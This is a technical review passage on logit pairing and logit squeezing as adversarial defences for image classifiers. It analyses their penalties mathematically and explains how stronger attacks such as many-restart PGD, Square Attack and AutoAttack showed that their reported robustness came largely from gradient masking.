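J + (2λ/m) Σᵢ ‖z(xᵢ) − z(xₖ)‖₂², with k = i + m/2

Here J is the ordinary cross-entropy loss, and the sum runs over the m/2 pairs. With ten equally common classes, about 90% of random pairs contain two different classes, so the two terms conflict. On MNIST, for example, cross-entropy pushes the logits of a 3 and a 7 apart, while the penalty pulls them together.

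Kannan and colleagues suspected that the pairs themselves mattered less than a side effect. A network can reduce the distance between its logit vectors by making all of them smaller, and small logits keep it from becoming overconfident. To test this, they dropped the pairs and penalised the size of each image's logits directly. They described this method, logit squeezing, only in words. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, write it as

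J + (λ/m) Σᵢ ‖z(xᵢ)‖

where J is again the ordinary cross-entropy loss and the norm can be of any type. Liu and colleagues give a slightly different rationale for both clean methods, namely that abnormally large logits are a sign of an adversarial example.

Clean logit pairing and logit squeezing use the same training step except for the penalty. The trainer draws a batch, adds fresh Gaussian noise to every pixel and runs one forward pass to get the logits. Both the cross-entropy loss and the penalty use these logits, and one backward pass through their sum gives the weight update. The penalty takes a few operations per logit, regardless of network depth or image size.

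Kannan and colleagues noted that their best results with clean pairing relied on the noise, but they gave no noise level and released no models trained with either clean method. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore had to train their own models for *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018). On MNIST, they used λ = 0.5 and noise with σ = 0.5 on the 0–1 pixel scale, and trained for 500 passes through the data in batches of 200.

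### Results on MNIST and SVHN

For MNIST, Kannan and colleagues used the same 40-step PGD attack as Mądry and colleagues, with the standard budget of 0.3 on the 0–1 scale. For SVHN, they used 10 steps of size 3 within a budget of 12 on the 0–255 scale. The transferred images for MNIST came from a separately trained copy of the adversarially trained network.

| Dataset | Training | White-box PGD | Transferred PGD | No attack |
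|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | PGD adversarial training | 93.2% | 96.0% | 98.8% |
| MNIST | Logit squeezing | 86.4% | 96.8% | 99.0% |
| SVHN | PGD adversarial training | 44.4% | 55.4% | 96.9% |
| SVHN | Clean logit pairing | 39.1% | 55.8% | 95.5% |

Clean logit pairing and logit squeezing came within five to seven points of adversarial training in the white-box tests and slightly beat it on transferred images. On MNIST, clean logit pairing did a little worse than squeezing. Noise alone gave about 25% accuracy on MNIST, so the logit penalty appeared to add about 60 points.

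The transferred images are weak evidence, since the networks that Shafahi and colleagues trained on noise alone also did well on such images but failed under white-box attacks. The white-box column matters more, but its MNIST results come from a single PGD run per image with standard settings. Mosbach and colleagues later used stronger attacks to cause misclassifications on almost all the images. Liu and colleagues found that neither clean method scales to CIFAR-10.

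Kannan and colleagues made their largest claim for adversarial pairing on ImageNet. They used targeted attacks with budgets of up to 16/255 on the 0–1 scale and at most ten steps. Under the worst of these attacks, adversarial training alone kept 3.9% accuracy, and adversarial pairing raised this to 27.9%. That improvement did not hold under attacks with more steps either. Adversarial pairing also needs attacked images for every batch, so it lacks the computational savings that make clean pairing and squeezing attractive.

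### Why the two penalties nearly coincide

A short calculation supports the suspicion that clean pairing works through the size of the logits. Let z be the logit vector of a randomly chosen training image and μ its average over the data. Let V be the total variance, which is the sum of the variances of the individual logits. For two images drawn independently, the expected squared distance is

E‖z₁ − z₂‖² = 2·E‖z‖² − 2‖μ‖² = 2V

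because the cross term, E[z₁·z₂], equals ‖μ‖² when the draws are independent. If squeezing also uses the squared norm, its expected penalty is

E‖z‖² = V + ‖μ‖²

Clean pairing therefore penalises twice the variance of the logits, and squeezing penalises the variance plus the squared mean. Apart from the mean term, clean pairing with weight λ is the same as squeezing with weight 2λ, so at equal λ, clean pairing has the stronger penalty.

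With balanced classes, the mean hardly matters. The softmax depends only on differences between logits, so adding the same number to all ten of them leaves every probability unchanged. If the network treats the classes alike, the ten average logits are equal, and a squeezed network can bring them all to zero by changing the biases in its last layer, without changing the cross-entropy. With unbalanced classes, a network trained on far more examples of one class learns a higher average logit for that class, which squeezing penalises but clean pairing does not.

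Suppose that, for every image, a ten-class network gives the correct class a logit that exceeds each of the others by g. The logit vectors of two images from different classes then differ by g in two positions, so their squared distance is 2g². Since 90% of random pairs have different classes, the average pairing penalty is 1.8g². After centring, the correct logit is 0.9g and the other nine are −0.1g, so the squeezing penalty is 0.81g² + 9 × 0.01g² = 0.9g², which is half the average pairing penalty.

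In this example, all the variance is between classes. Real logits also vary within a class, and V includes both kinds of variance. Low cross-entropy requires the classes to be apart, but a large spread among correctly classified images of the same class does little to reduce it. Both penalties thus favour tight clusters of logits, one for each class.

### Where the logits stop growing

With two classes, a single logit z is enough. Let it be positive when the network favours the correct class, which then has the probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The cross-entropy loss, log(1 + e⁻ᶻ), keeps falling as z grows and has no minimum, so training pushes z towards infinity, though more and more weakly. A squeezing penalty with a weight of 0.5 changes the loss to

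log(1 + e⁻ᶻ) + 0.5z²

The first term has slope −(1 − p) and the second has slope z. They cancel when z = 1 − p, which gives z ≈ 0.40 and p ≈ 0.60. A network that reached this minimum on every image would classify all of them correctly, but with only 60% confidence. If the second term has a tenth of the weight, the minimum moves to z ≈ 1.63 and the confidence rises to 84%. With a hundredth of the weight, z ≈ 3.36 and the confidence is 97%.

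The exact form of the penalty also matters. The formulas from Liu and colleagues and from Wiyatno and colleagues use the norm rather than its square. In the two-class case, this replaces 0.5z² with 0.5|z|, whose slope of 0.5 is larger than 1 − p for every positive z. The minimum is then at z = 0, where the network gives both classes equal probability. For a weight w below 0.5, the norm leads to a confidence of 1 − w, so a weight of 0.1 gives 90%.

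With ten classes and λ = 0.5, the clean pairing loss for the symmetrical network above is

log(1 + 9e⁻ᵍ) + 0.9g²

The loss is lowest at g ≈ 0.47, where the correct class has a probability of 15%, not far above the 10% from random guessing. If the code averages the squared differences over the ten logits instead of summing them, the penalty is ten times weaker and the minimum moves to g ≈ 2.44, where the probability is 56%. A published value of λ is therefore hard to interpret without the code.

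Low confidence also makes the Gaussian noise more effective. The factor p(1 − p), which makes the effect of noise fade in a confident linear model, is 0.24 at a confidence of 60%, close to its maximum. In addition, the squeezing penalty itself increases with the noise. For a linear score with weights w, the squared logit averaged over noisy copies of an image is

z² + σ²‖w‖₂²

The second term is ordinary weight decay, and it does not weaken as the model becomes more confident. This may partly explain why noise and a penalty together did much better on MNIST than noise alone.

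### Small logits in adversarial pairing

Summers and Dinneen (2019), in *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods*, asked whether adversarial pairing also works by making the logits smaller. Their argument starts by writing a clean logit as γa and the matching attacked logit as γa′, where γ is a scale that all logits share. The pairing penalty for the two is

½γ²(a − a′)²

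The slope of the pairing penalty with respect to γ is γ(a − a′)², so a training step on this penalty moves γ towards zero unless the two logits are already equal. The cross-entropy term keeps γ from reaching zero.

On CIFAR-10, the variance of the logits was 8.31 after standard adversarial training and 4.02 after adversarial pairing. Adding squeezing to standard adversarial training recovered slightly more than half of the improvement that pairing had brought under a ten-step PGD attack. Adding squeezing to a network already trained with adversarial pairing reduced accuracy under attack at every strength tested.

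The logit squeezing result is the most direct evidence for the small-logits hypothesis, because squeezing gives the network no information about which clean image belongs with which attacked one. But a ten-step attack is weak, and the experiment cannot show whether the network has fewer adversarial examples or ones that are harder to find.

### Rescaling changes no decision

Small logits alone cannot make a network robust. Dividing all the logits of a trained network by ten leaves the largest logit the largest for every input, so the network's predictions, adversarial examples and robust accuracy stay the same. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) makes this point and adds that shifting all the logits by the same constant has no effect either.

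Their estimate of how far an image is from the decision boundary shows why the scale drops out. If the correct class is y and its rival is j, the L∞ distance is approximately

(z_y − z_j) / ‖∇z_y − ∇z_j‖₁

where the gradients are with respect to the pixels. If the correct class leads by 4 and the norm in the denominator is 20, the distance is 0.2. After division by ten, the lead is 0.4, the norm is 2, and the distance is still 0.2. A penalty can increase the distance only by changing the shape of the function, so that the lead shrinks less than the gradients do.

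Rescaling a network's logits can greatly change its measured accuracy under PGD, because PGD usually follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, which depends on logit scale. Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a CIFAR-10 network that other researchers had trained with a special loss function and no adversarial examples. At a budget of 8/255 on the 0–1 scale, the network's accuracy under PGD was 90.2%. When they divided the logits by a million and reran PGD, accuracy fell to 12.9%, or to 2.5% with larger steps. Their own attack, which uses differences between logits and is unaffected by logit scale, reduced the original network's accuracy to 0.3%. PGD had mostly failed on the original network because its huge logits saturated the softmax and left no usable gradient.

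The same effect probably explains some results in Xuan, Yang and Li's *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification* (2025). They divided the logits by a constant, the temperature, during training but not during the attacks. A CIFAR-10 network trained at a temperature of 100 kept 94.3% accuracy under 20-step PGD at a budget of 8/255 (0–1 scale), while one trained at the usual temperature of 1 kept none. Xuan and colleagues interpret this as robustness. But a network trained on logits divided by 100 has to make them very large to fit the labels, and without the division these large logits can saturate the softmax. Under Carlini and Wagner's attack, the same network's accuracy was only 37.3%. Even that is probably too high, since this attack left the ordinary network with 19.2% accuracy, whereas PGD had reduced it to zero.

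In *Random Logit Scaling*, Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026) deliberately rescale the logits. Their defence multiplies them by a random number before each answer, which confuses attackers who query the model and compare its confidence scores. They state that the method does not stop attacks that use only the predicted label, because the label never changes.

In all these cases, the network's scores mislead the attacker without any change in its decisions. Squeezing has the opposite effect on the softmax, because small logits keep it far from saturation. A squeezed network's high accuracy under PGD must have another cause. Scale still has some influence, since the cross-entropy gradient is a weighted sum over the wrong classes:

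Σ pⱼ · (∇zⱼ − ∇z_y), summed over all j ≠ y

When the logits are large, nearly all the weight falls on the wrong class with the largest logit, but when they are tiny, all nine wrong classes get about the same weight. The attack may then use much of its budget on classes it cannot reach. An attack on differences between logits avoids this problem too.

A recent defence allows a test of this kind. In *Neural Uncertainty Principle*, Zhang, Lou and colleagues (2026) train without adversarial examples and mask the parts of each image that interact most strongly with the gradient of the loss. With masking alone, a ResNet-18 had 1.3% accuracy under a version of AutoPGD that divides the correct class's logit margin by another difference between logits, so that the scale cancels. When they added a logit penalty and a term that rewards consistent outputs for different views of an image, accuracy under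 this attack rose to 43.3%, with 87.6% on clean images. A change of scale alone could not have produced this gain.

The measured accuracy may still overstate the network's robustness. The same network kept 62.7% accuracy under 20-step PGD but only 36.9% under AutoPGD with the cross-entropy loss, which searches more effectively for the same kind of adversarial example. An even better search may lower accuracy further. The gain also varied with the architecture. Under the scale-free attack, accuracy rose from 0.2% to 28.4% for one of the other networks but only from 14.0% to 15.9% for another, and both lost accuracy under the cross-entropy attacks.

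### What a penalty changes in a linear model

If scale does not matter, the remaining question is how a penalty changes the direction of a model's weights. Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization*, answer it for linear classifiers. They minimise

(1 − α) · log(1 + e⁻ᶻ) + α · f(z)

where z is again positive for a correct answer, f is a convex function that treats positive and negative logits alike, and α lies between 0 and 1. In their experiments f(z) = z², and α = 1/3 gives the two-class example with its minimum at 0.40. Label smoothing is another member of this family.

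If a flat boundary can separate the classes, training without a penalty makes the weights grow without limit, and their direction approaches the one with the widest margin between the boundary and the nearest training images. Adding a penalty gives every image the same finite target z*. A linear model usually cannot produce exactly z* for every image, so training brings the logits as close to it as possible. With more than two classes, each class has its own target vector.

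For Gaussian data, Beck and colleagues derive the resulting direction exactly. The logits w·x are then Gaussian as well, so the average loss depends only on their mean and their standard deviation. Making w longer or shorter changes both by the same factor and leaves their ratio unchanged. For a given mean, a convex loss increases with the spread. The best direction is therefore the one with the smallest standard deviation relative to the mean, which is

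w ∝ Σ⁻¹μ

Here μ is the average input after multiplying each input by its label (+1 or −1), and Σ is the covariance matrix. This direction is Fisher's linear discriminant, a method from 1936. The strength of the penalty changes only the length of w, so it should barely affect accuracy. Beck and colleagues found this pattern in a linear classifier trained on features from a fixed ResNet-18. Accuracy jumped as soon as α was above zero and then levelled off.

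These results concern accuracy on new data that has not been attacked. Another of their theorems shows how far this can diverge from accuracy on attacked data. Suppose some directions in the data contain only noise, and there are more training examples than dimensions. With a penalty, test accuracy does not depend on the strength of that noise, because if the noise is half as strong, training doubles the weights in those directions, which leaves the logits unchanged. But an attacker's perturbation of fixed size in one of those directions then moves the score twice as far.

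Fisher's discriminant can itself be very fragile. For example, it might use two independent features, each with its sign adjusted so that positive values favour the correct class. The first has a mean and standard deviation of 1. The second has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.05, which makes it weak but very reliable. The formula divides each feature's mean by its variance, giving weights of 1 and 40. The classifier therefore relies mainly on the second feature, which an attacker can cancel with a change of 0.1.

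Gaussian noise in training changes this, because it adds σ² to both variances. With σ = 0.5, they become 1.25 and 0.2525, and the weights become 0.8 and 0.4. For a linear model, the worst perturbation within an L∞ budget is known exactly, so robust accuracy is easy to calculate:

| Training | Weights | No attack | Worst case, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit penalty | 1 and 40 | 98.7% | 7.6% |
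| Logit penalty and noise, σ = 0.5 | 0.8 and 0.4 | 85.3% | 77.3% |

Both rows include the penalty, so the whole difference comes from the noise. The noise makes the weak feature less useful to the classifier, but it also lowers accuracy on unattacked inputs by 13 points.

Images contain hundreds of pixels, and this protection fails when there are many weak features. With 400 independent copies of the second feature instead of one, training with noise still gives each copy a weight of only 0.4. Together, the copies raise the average score to 16.6, but an attack with a budget of 0.2 can lower it by 31.8, so the model misclassifies almost every attacked input.

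## Stronger attacks on the paired and squeezed models

The worst perturbation within a budget can be computed with one formula for a linear model, but an attacker has to search for it on a deep network. Kannan and colleagues based their figures for clean logit pairing and logit squeezing on a single short PGD search per image. Two other groups ran more thorough searches before the end of 2018.

### More steps against adversarial pairing

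Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) ran the earlier of the two tests in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, four months after the original paper. They attacked an ImageNet network that Kannan and colleagues had trained with adversarial pairing and released with their code. The released evaluation code ran PGD for 20 steps. Running 100 steps already lowered accuracy considerably, so Engstrom and colleagues wrote their own version and ran it for up to 1,000. At a budget of 16/255 on the 0–1 scale, the network assigned the attacker's chosen wrong class to 98.6% of the attacked images and the correct class to only 0.6%, compared with a published accuracy of 27.9%. An untargeted attack, which succeeds if it causes any error, reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

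Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result in private correspondence, but said the figures in their paper came from different models, which they had not released and were still investigating. The attack was therefore conclusive only for the released network, and the 27.9% figure remained unchecked.

Engstrom and colleagues also pointed to two ways in which adversarial pairing departs from Mądry and colleagues' min-max problem. Its loss includes clean images, whereas the min-max problem counts only the worst perturbation of each image. Its training attacks are also targeted, so they push each image towards one particular wrong class and may miss an easier error. When Engstrom's team plotted the loss around individual test images, the paired network's surface was sometimes bumpier than an ordinary network's, and lower close to the image. PGD needed more steps on the paired network for nearly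 every image, but at the full budget both networks' accuracy fell to roughly 0%.

### Retraining the fast defences

Clean pairing and squeezing, the two methods that need no attacked images, had their own test in October 2018, when Mosbach and colleagues retrained them with Gaussian noise. They attacked 1,000 random test images per dataset with full access to the network. Instead of accepting the usual PGD settings, they searched a grid of step sizes and step counts for the most harmful combination, then repeated the attack from many random starting points. These are the MNIST results at a budget of 0.3 on the 0–1 scale:

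| Training | No attack | 40 steps of 0.01, one run | 200 steps of 0.2, one run | 200 steps of 0.2, 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Clean logit pairing | 98.8% | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 98.8% | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| PGD adversarial training | 98.9% | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

More and larger attack steps removed about half of the apparent robustness of the paired and squeezed networks, and restarts removed most of the rest. The adversarially trained network lost seven points in total.

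The retrained squeezing network was already weaker under the standard attack than the original, which scored 86.4% according to Kannan and colleagues. The originals may therefore have been somewhat more robust than these copies. But the evidence for the originals came from the same standard attack, which overstated the copies' robustness by at least 58 points.

On CIFAR-10, Mosbach and colleagues used a budget of 16/255, twice the usual. They also tested Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, with attacks aimed at a random wrong class. In the table, the standard attack is one run of 10 steps of size 2/255, and the strongest is 100 runs of 400 steps of size 4/255.

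| Training | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, strongest | Tiny ImageNet, standard | Tiny ImageNet, strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| Clean logit pairing | 2.8% | 0.0% | 12.2% | 0.7% |
| Logit squeezing | 27.0% | 1.7% | 12.8% | 0.8% |
| Half the images attacked | 18.6% | 7.3% | 25.1% | 9.4% |
| Half attacked, adversarial pairing | 21.8% | 10.5% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
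| All images attacked | 16.0% | 6.7% | 25.5% | 16.3% |
| All attacked, adversarial pairing | 19.0% | 6.4% | 25.4% | 16.5% |

On CIFAR-10, squeezing was more accurate than every form of adversarial training under the standard attack, but less accurate than all of them under the strongest attack. A weak attack can therefore reverse a ranking as well as inflate accuracy figures. The adversarially trained networks also did badly, because the perturbation budget was so large. On Tiny ImageNet, accuracy fell to 0.0% for both clean pairing and squeezing when the attack targeted the network's least likely class.

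Adversarial pairing did better, though it fell far short of its original claims. The accuracy of the Tiny ImageNet network that Kannan and colleagues had released dropped from 31.8% to 3.6%. When half of the training images were attacked, adding the pairing term raised accuracy under the strongest attack by 1.7 points on MNIST (from 88.2% to 89.9%), 3.2 on CIFAR-10 and 4.1 on Tiny ImageNet. When all the training images were attacked, the term lowered this accuracy by 2.3 points on MNIST and 0.3 on CIFAR-10. On Tiny ImageNet, it raised accuracy under attack by 0.2 points but lowered accuracy on clean images by 4.2. With 1,000 test images, each of these accuracies has a standard error of about one point, so several of the differences could be due to chance. Mosbach and colleagues left open whether the gains reflect robustness or come from a loss surface that is harder to search.

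The same experiments partly support the objection to targeted attacks in training. The Tiny ImageNet networks in the table trained on images perturbed towards the least likely class. When Mosbach and colleagues used untargeted attacks instead, the network trained with half its images attacked had 17.9% accuracy under attack, up from 9.4%. But when all the training images were attacked, untargeted training did worse than targeted training (12.5% against 16.3%), and accuracy on clean images fell to 19.6%.

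### Why the standard attack failed

Part of the problem is how far PGD can move each pixel. The usual MNIST attack takes 40 steps of 0.01, so a pixel can move at most 0.4 in total. A black pixel can only get lighter, by at most 0.3, and needs 30 of the 40 steps to cross that range. If the gradient points the wrong way at first, the attack has few steps left to reverse direction. With steps of 0.2, a pixel crosses the range in two steps, and over 200 steps the attack can change direction many times.

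Large steps also help PGD leave a local maximum, a point where the loss is higher than anywhere nearby but lower than elsewhere in the budget. Mosbach and colleagues looked for such points by plotting the loss over flat slices through image space, each centred on a test image and running along two random directions. For the MNIST network with clean pairing, the plots showed many local maxima. A gradient attack that starts near one of them climbs to it and stays there, even if the image at that point is still correctly classified.

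The plots alone don't prove that a network is weak. On CIFAR-10, the squeezed network had local maxima around only some of the images. On MNIST, a network trained with adversarial pairing and an ordinary cross-entropy loss on clean images had a local maximum at the test image, which should badly hinder an attack, but it kept 88.9% accuracy even after 10,000 restarts. The MNIST plots show only two random directions in a 784-dimensional space, which is very little of the space an attack can search.

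The final losses of all 10,000 runs on the same image gave more direct evidence. A loss above −ln(0.1), or about 2.3, means the correct class has a probability below 0.1. The other nine classes then share more than 0.9, so at least one must be more probable than the correct class, and the image is misclassified. For some images, PGD reached such a loss on the clean pairing network only from a favourable starting point.

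A handful of restarts would not have been enough. If one starting point in a thousand leads to an adversarial example, a single run has a 0.1% chance of finding one, and 20 runs, the number Mądry and colleagues used, have about a 2% chance. An attack with 10,000 runs almost always finds one.

The drawback is that 10,000 runs of 200 steps on each of 1,000 images take two billion PGD steps. PGD adversarial training would take as many in about 830 passes through the 60,000 MNIST training images. Discovering that a zero-knowledge method had failed would therefore have taken far more computation than a defender saved by choosing it.

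### A random search without gradients

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, found a much cheaper way. Their attack ignores gradients and needs only the network's scores for each class. Its loss is the margin of the correct class,

z_y − max over i ≠ y of zᵢ

which turns negative as soon as the image is misclassified. The search for an L∞ perturbation works as follows:

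1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each of which raises or lowers its pixels by the full budget ε at random.
2. Pick a square at a random position and, in each colour channel, set all the pixels in it to either ε above or ε below their original values.
3. Run the network on the new image. Keep the change if the margin has become smaller, and undo it otherwise.
4. Repeat with gradually smaller squares until the margin is negative or the queries run out.

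In the tests on squeezed and paired networks, the first squares covered 30% of the image, making them 15 pixels wide on MNIST. Their area halved eight times during the search, so the last ones were single pixels. The attack compares the margins of two images instead of following a gradient, so bumps in the loss between them do not affect it. The early changes are also large enough to move the search well away from a local maximum.

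Changing square blocks of pixels works well against convolutional networks because their filters each respond to a small square patch of the image. For a given number of changed pixels, a square contains more complete patches than any other shape. On an ordinary ImageNet network, the attack needed an average of 73 queries with squares and 339 when it changed the same number of scattered pixels.

Andriushchenko and colleagues ran the attack on the networks that Mosbach and colleagues had published, with at most 20,000 queries per image and the same budgets as before.

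| Network | Standard PGD, one run | Strongest PGD, with restarts | Square Attack, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 4.1% | 6.1% |
| MNIST, logit squeezing | 70.6% | 5.0% | 2.6% |
| CIFAR-10, clean logit pairing | 2.8% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| CIFAR-10, logit squeezing | 27.0% | 1.7% | 7.2% |

On MNIST, one run did about as well as PGD with 10,000 restarts against pairing, and better against squeezing. It took at most 20,000 forward passes per image, while the PGD attack took up to two million forward passes and as many backward passes. On CIFAR-10, PGD with restarts remained stronger, most clearly against squeezing. The lowest figure in each row is the tightest upper bound on robust accuracy, and all four are at most 4.1%.

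Avoiding the network's own gradients did not by itself make an attack strong. Two other query attacks, Bandits and SignHunter, estimate the gradient or its signs from changes in the scores, so a bumpy surface can mislead them in much the same way. On the squeezed MNIST network, Bandits left 37.3% accuracy and SignHunter 65.7%. The Square Attack does not break every defense either. With 50 restarts, it left the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues at 88.25% accuracy, almost the same as the best white-box result of 88.13%.

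### Low confidence and misleading gradients

Both logit penalties produce small logits and hesitant predictions. Label smoothing does something similar through the training targets, and experiments with it give a closer view of how such networks mislead an attack. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, trained a CIFAR-10 network without noise or attacked images but with extreme smoothing. Its target probabilities were 0.19 for the correct class and 0.09 for each of the others. The logits of an ordinary network ranged from about −5 to 15, and those of the smoothed one from −0.08 to 0.7. At a budget of 8/255 on the 0–1 scale, they compared it with an adversarially trained network:

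| Attack | Label smoothing | PGD adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.74% | 86.83% |
| FGSM | 67.17% | 56.88% |
| PGD, 20 steps, cross-entropy | 74.83% | 51.24% |
| PGD, 20 steps, logit margin | 74.10% | 50.73% |
| AutoPGD, 100 steps | 6.86% | 49.35% |
| PGD with diversified starts, 20 runs | 0.15% | 49.13% |
| PGD images from an ordinary network | 8.15% | 85.15% |

Replacing cross-entropy with the logit margin made almost no difference, so a badly scaled softmax cannot be the main obstacle. The choice of starting point mattered most. The attack with diversified starts, which begins each run from a point chosen to produce a different pattern of logits, succeeded on nearly every image. In the last row, the gradient of an ordinary network was far better for finding the smoothed network's errors than the smoothed network's own gradient.

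Fu and colleagues still considered label smoothing useful when someone needs a modest defence quickly, since it adds almost no computation and defeats the most common attacks. Their transfer result weakens that argument, because an attacker who knows nothing about the defence can train an ordinary network, run plain PGD on it and fool the smoothed network on more than 90% of images.

In *Imbalanced Gradients*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020) proposed an explanation for such failures. The margin loss has two parts, one for raising the logit of the strongest wrong class and one for lowering the logit of the correct class. PGD follows the sum of their gradients, so if one gradient is much larger and points the opposite way from the other, it alone determines the direction of the attack.

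The illustration uses a single input at x = 0, which the attacker may move by up to 2 in either direction. As x increases, both logits fall, but the correct one falls faster. The margin therefore shrinks, and PGD moves to x = 2, where the correct class is still ahead. An attack that only raised the wrong class's logit would have moved to x = −2, where the wrong class wins.

Ma and colleagues based an attack on this idea. For the first 20 of its 100 steps, the attack changes only one of the two logits, switching to the other at each restart. The other 80 steps use the full margin. Within each stage, the step size shrinks from twice the budget to zero.

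Ma and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with and without label smoothing. Smoothing raised an ordinary network's accuracy under PGD from zero to 10.86%, but the two-stage attack brought it back to zero. In an adversarially trained network, smoothing appeared to add almost six points under PGD (51.15% against 45.32%), but under the two-stage attack the two versions were nearly equal, at 44.54% and 44.70%. Three published defences that combine adversarial training with smoothed labels lost 22 to 28 points of accuracy when Ma and colleagues replaced PGD with their attack.

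Ma and colleagues suspect that smoothing causes the imbalance because it pushes the scores of all the wrong classes towards the same value, which flattens the gradients of those scores. They did not test clean pairing or squeezing, but both also favour equal logits for the wrong classes, so they may cause the same imbalance.

Lee, Bae and Yoon (2021), in *Gradient Masking of Label Smoothing in Adversarial Robustness*, studied label smoothing together with Gaussian noise, the usual zero-knowledge combination, and also concluded that smoothing does not make a network more robust. They propose judging robustness by the curvature of the loss surface, which should be small in a robust network, and by a check based on black-box attacks. Their evaluation lowered the measured performance by up to 32% for some defences that rely on gradient masking. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) also examines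 label smoothing in adversarial training as a possible cause of gradient masking.

A model's confidence can mislead an attacker even if training did not make it misleading. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this on text classifiers in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*. Attackers of text classifiers replace words or characters and observe how the model's confidence changes. Raina and colleagues took a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative and divided its logits by different temperatures. A very high temperature lowered its average confidence to 50.00007%, and a very low one raised it to 99.98%. Neither changed any predictions, so accuracy without an attack stayed at 89.0%.

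Under an attack that alters characters, the original model kept 20.1% accuracy, the underconfident version 32.2% and the overconfident one 65.6%. When a model's confidence barely moves, the attacker can hardly tell a useful edit from a useless one. The attacker can overcome this by choosing a new temperature, crafting the adversarial texts on the rescaled model and submitting them to the original, which makes the same decisions as the rescaled one. Raina and colleagues first chose the temperature that best fitted the correct labels of some clean texts. This lowered the overconfident model's accuracy to 21.6% but left the underconfident one at 31.5%. They then searched directly for the temperature at which the attack did the most damage, which lowered the underconfident model's accuracy to 22.0%.

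They also trained models at a temperature of 200 and corrected the confidence before attacking. Under the same attack, accuracy was 35.2%, compared with 21.1% for a model trained at the normal temperature. Some of the benefit of high-temperature training may therefore be real, at least for text, but only a test that corrects the confidence can distinguish it from an illusion of robustness.

Rescaling the logits is easy enough to try on any defence, and it helps when the gradient signal is too weak or the softmax is saturated. It could not have replaced the 10,000 restarts, though, because dividing all the logits by a constant does not move the local maxima of the logit margin. An attack stuck at one of them needs a different starting point or a longer step.

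### Warning signs of gradient masking

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences that a leading machine learning conference had accepted that year. Seven of them relied on masked gradients. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially. From this experience they drew up five signs that an attack is failing for the wrong reason:

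- A single-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- An attack without any limit on the perturbation does not reach 100% success.
- Random sampling within the budget, with 100,000 points or more, finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

The label-smoothed network clearly shows the first two. FGSM reduced its accuracy more than 20-step PGD did, and images transferred from an ordinary network reduced it far more than white-box PGD did.

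The signs were much less visible in the original results for squeezing. On MNIST, white-box PGD lowered accuracy more than transferred images did, as expected in a sound evaluation. A hint appeared only when Mosbach and colleagues ran SPSA, a black-box attack that estimates the gradient from the loss at random nearby points. SPSA reduced their squeezed network's accuracy to 54.1%, 16 points lower than under the standard white-box attack. It also beat standard PGD on the adversarially trained network, but by only two points.

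Athalye and colleagues caution that their list of warning signs may not cover every case of masking, and Ma and colleagues report that the usual checks do not detect imbalanced gradients. A warning sign is therefore good evidence against a robustness claim, but passing the checks supports the claim only weakly.

### AutoAttack and attacks adapted to the defence

Mosbach and colleagues had tuned PGD by hand for each network. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) tried to make such tuning unnecessary. They cite the broken logit defences as evidence that a fixed step size can make PGD fail, and name the cross-entropy loss as another cause of failure.

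Their replacement, AutoPGD, starts with steps of twice the budget, so that one step can carry a pixel from one edge of its range to the other. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size and returns to the best point found so far if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. It does the same if the highest loss has stopped improving at the current step size. The attack therefore searches widely at first and refines its result later. The user sets only the total number of steps.

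To remove the dependence on logit scale, Croce and Hein divide the margin by another difference between logits:

−(z_y − max over i ≠ y of zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. If the correct class has a logit of 0.5 and the next two have 0.4 and 0.1, the loss is −0.1/0.4 = −0.25. Multiplying all the logits by 100 leaves the loss unchanged, so neither a squeezed nor a saturated network benefits from the scale of its logits.

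AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings. Two use AutoPGD, one with cross-entropy and the other with a version of the scale-free loss that targets nine wrong classes in turn. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that crosses the decision boundary, and the fourth is the Square Attack with 5,000 queries. An image counts as robust only if it survives all four. Combining them matters because they fail in different ways. For example, AutoPGD with cross-entropy left the label-smoothed network with 6.86% accuracy, although almost no image survived all four attacks.

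Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. It gave a lower accuracy than the original paper had reported for all but two of them, and the difference was more than 10% for 13. Its fixed settings also perform about as well as a more specialised method. When Ma and colleagues replaced two of the four components with their two-stage attacks, the results on 17 adversarially trained networks changed by at most 0.4 points.

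Work on logits now routinely uses AutoAttack. In *Standard-Deviation-Inspired Regularization for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Fakorede, Atsague and Tian (2024) acknowledge the criticism that earlier logit penalties owed their gains to masked gradients. Their penalty works in the opposite direction, widening the gap between the correct class's probability and the rest during adversarial training. They test it with AutoAttack, Carlini and Wagner's attack, and SPSA.

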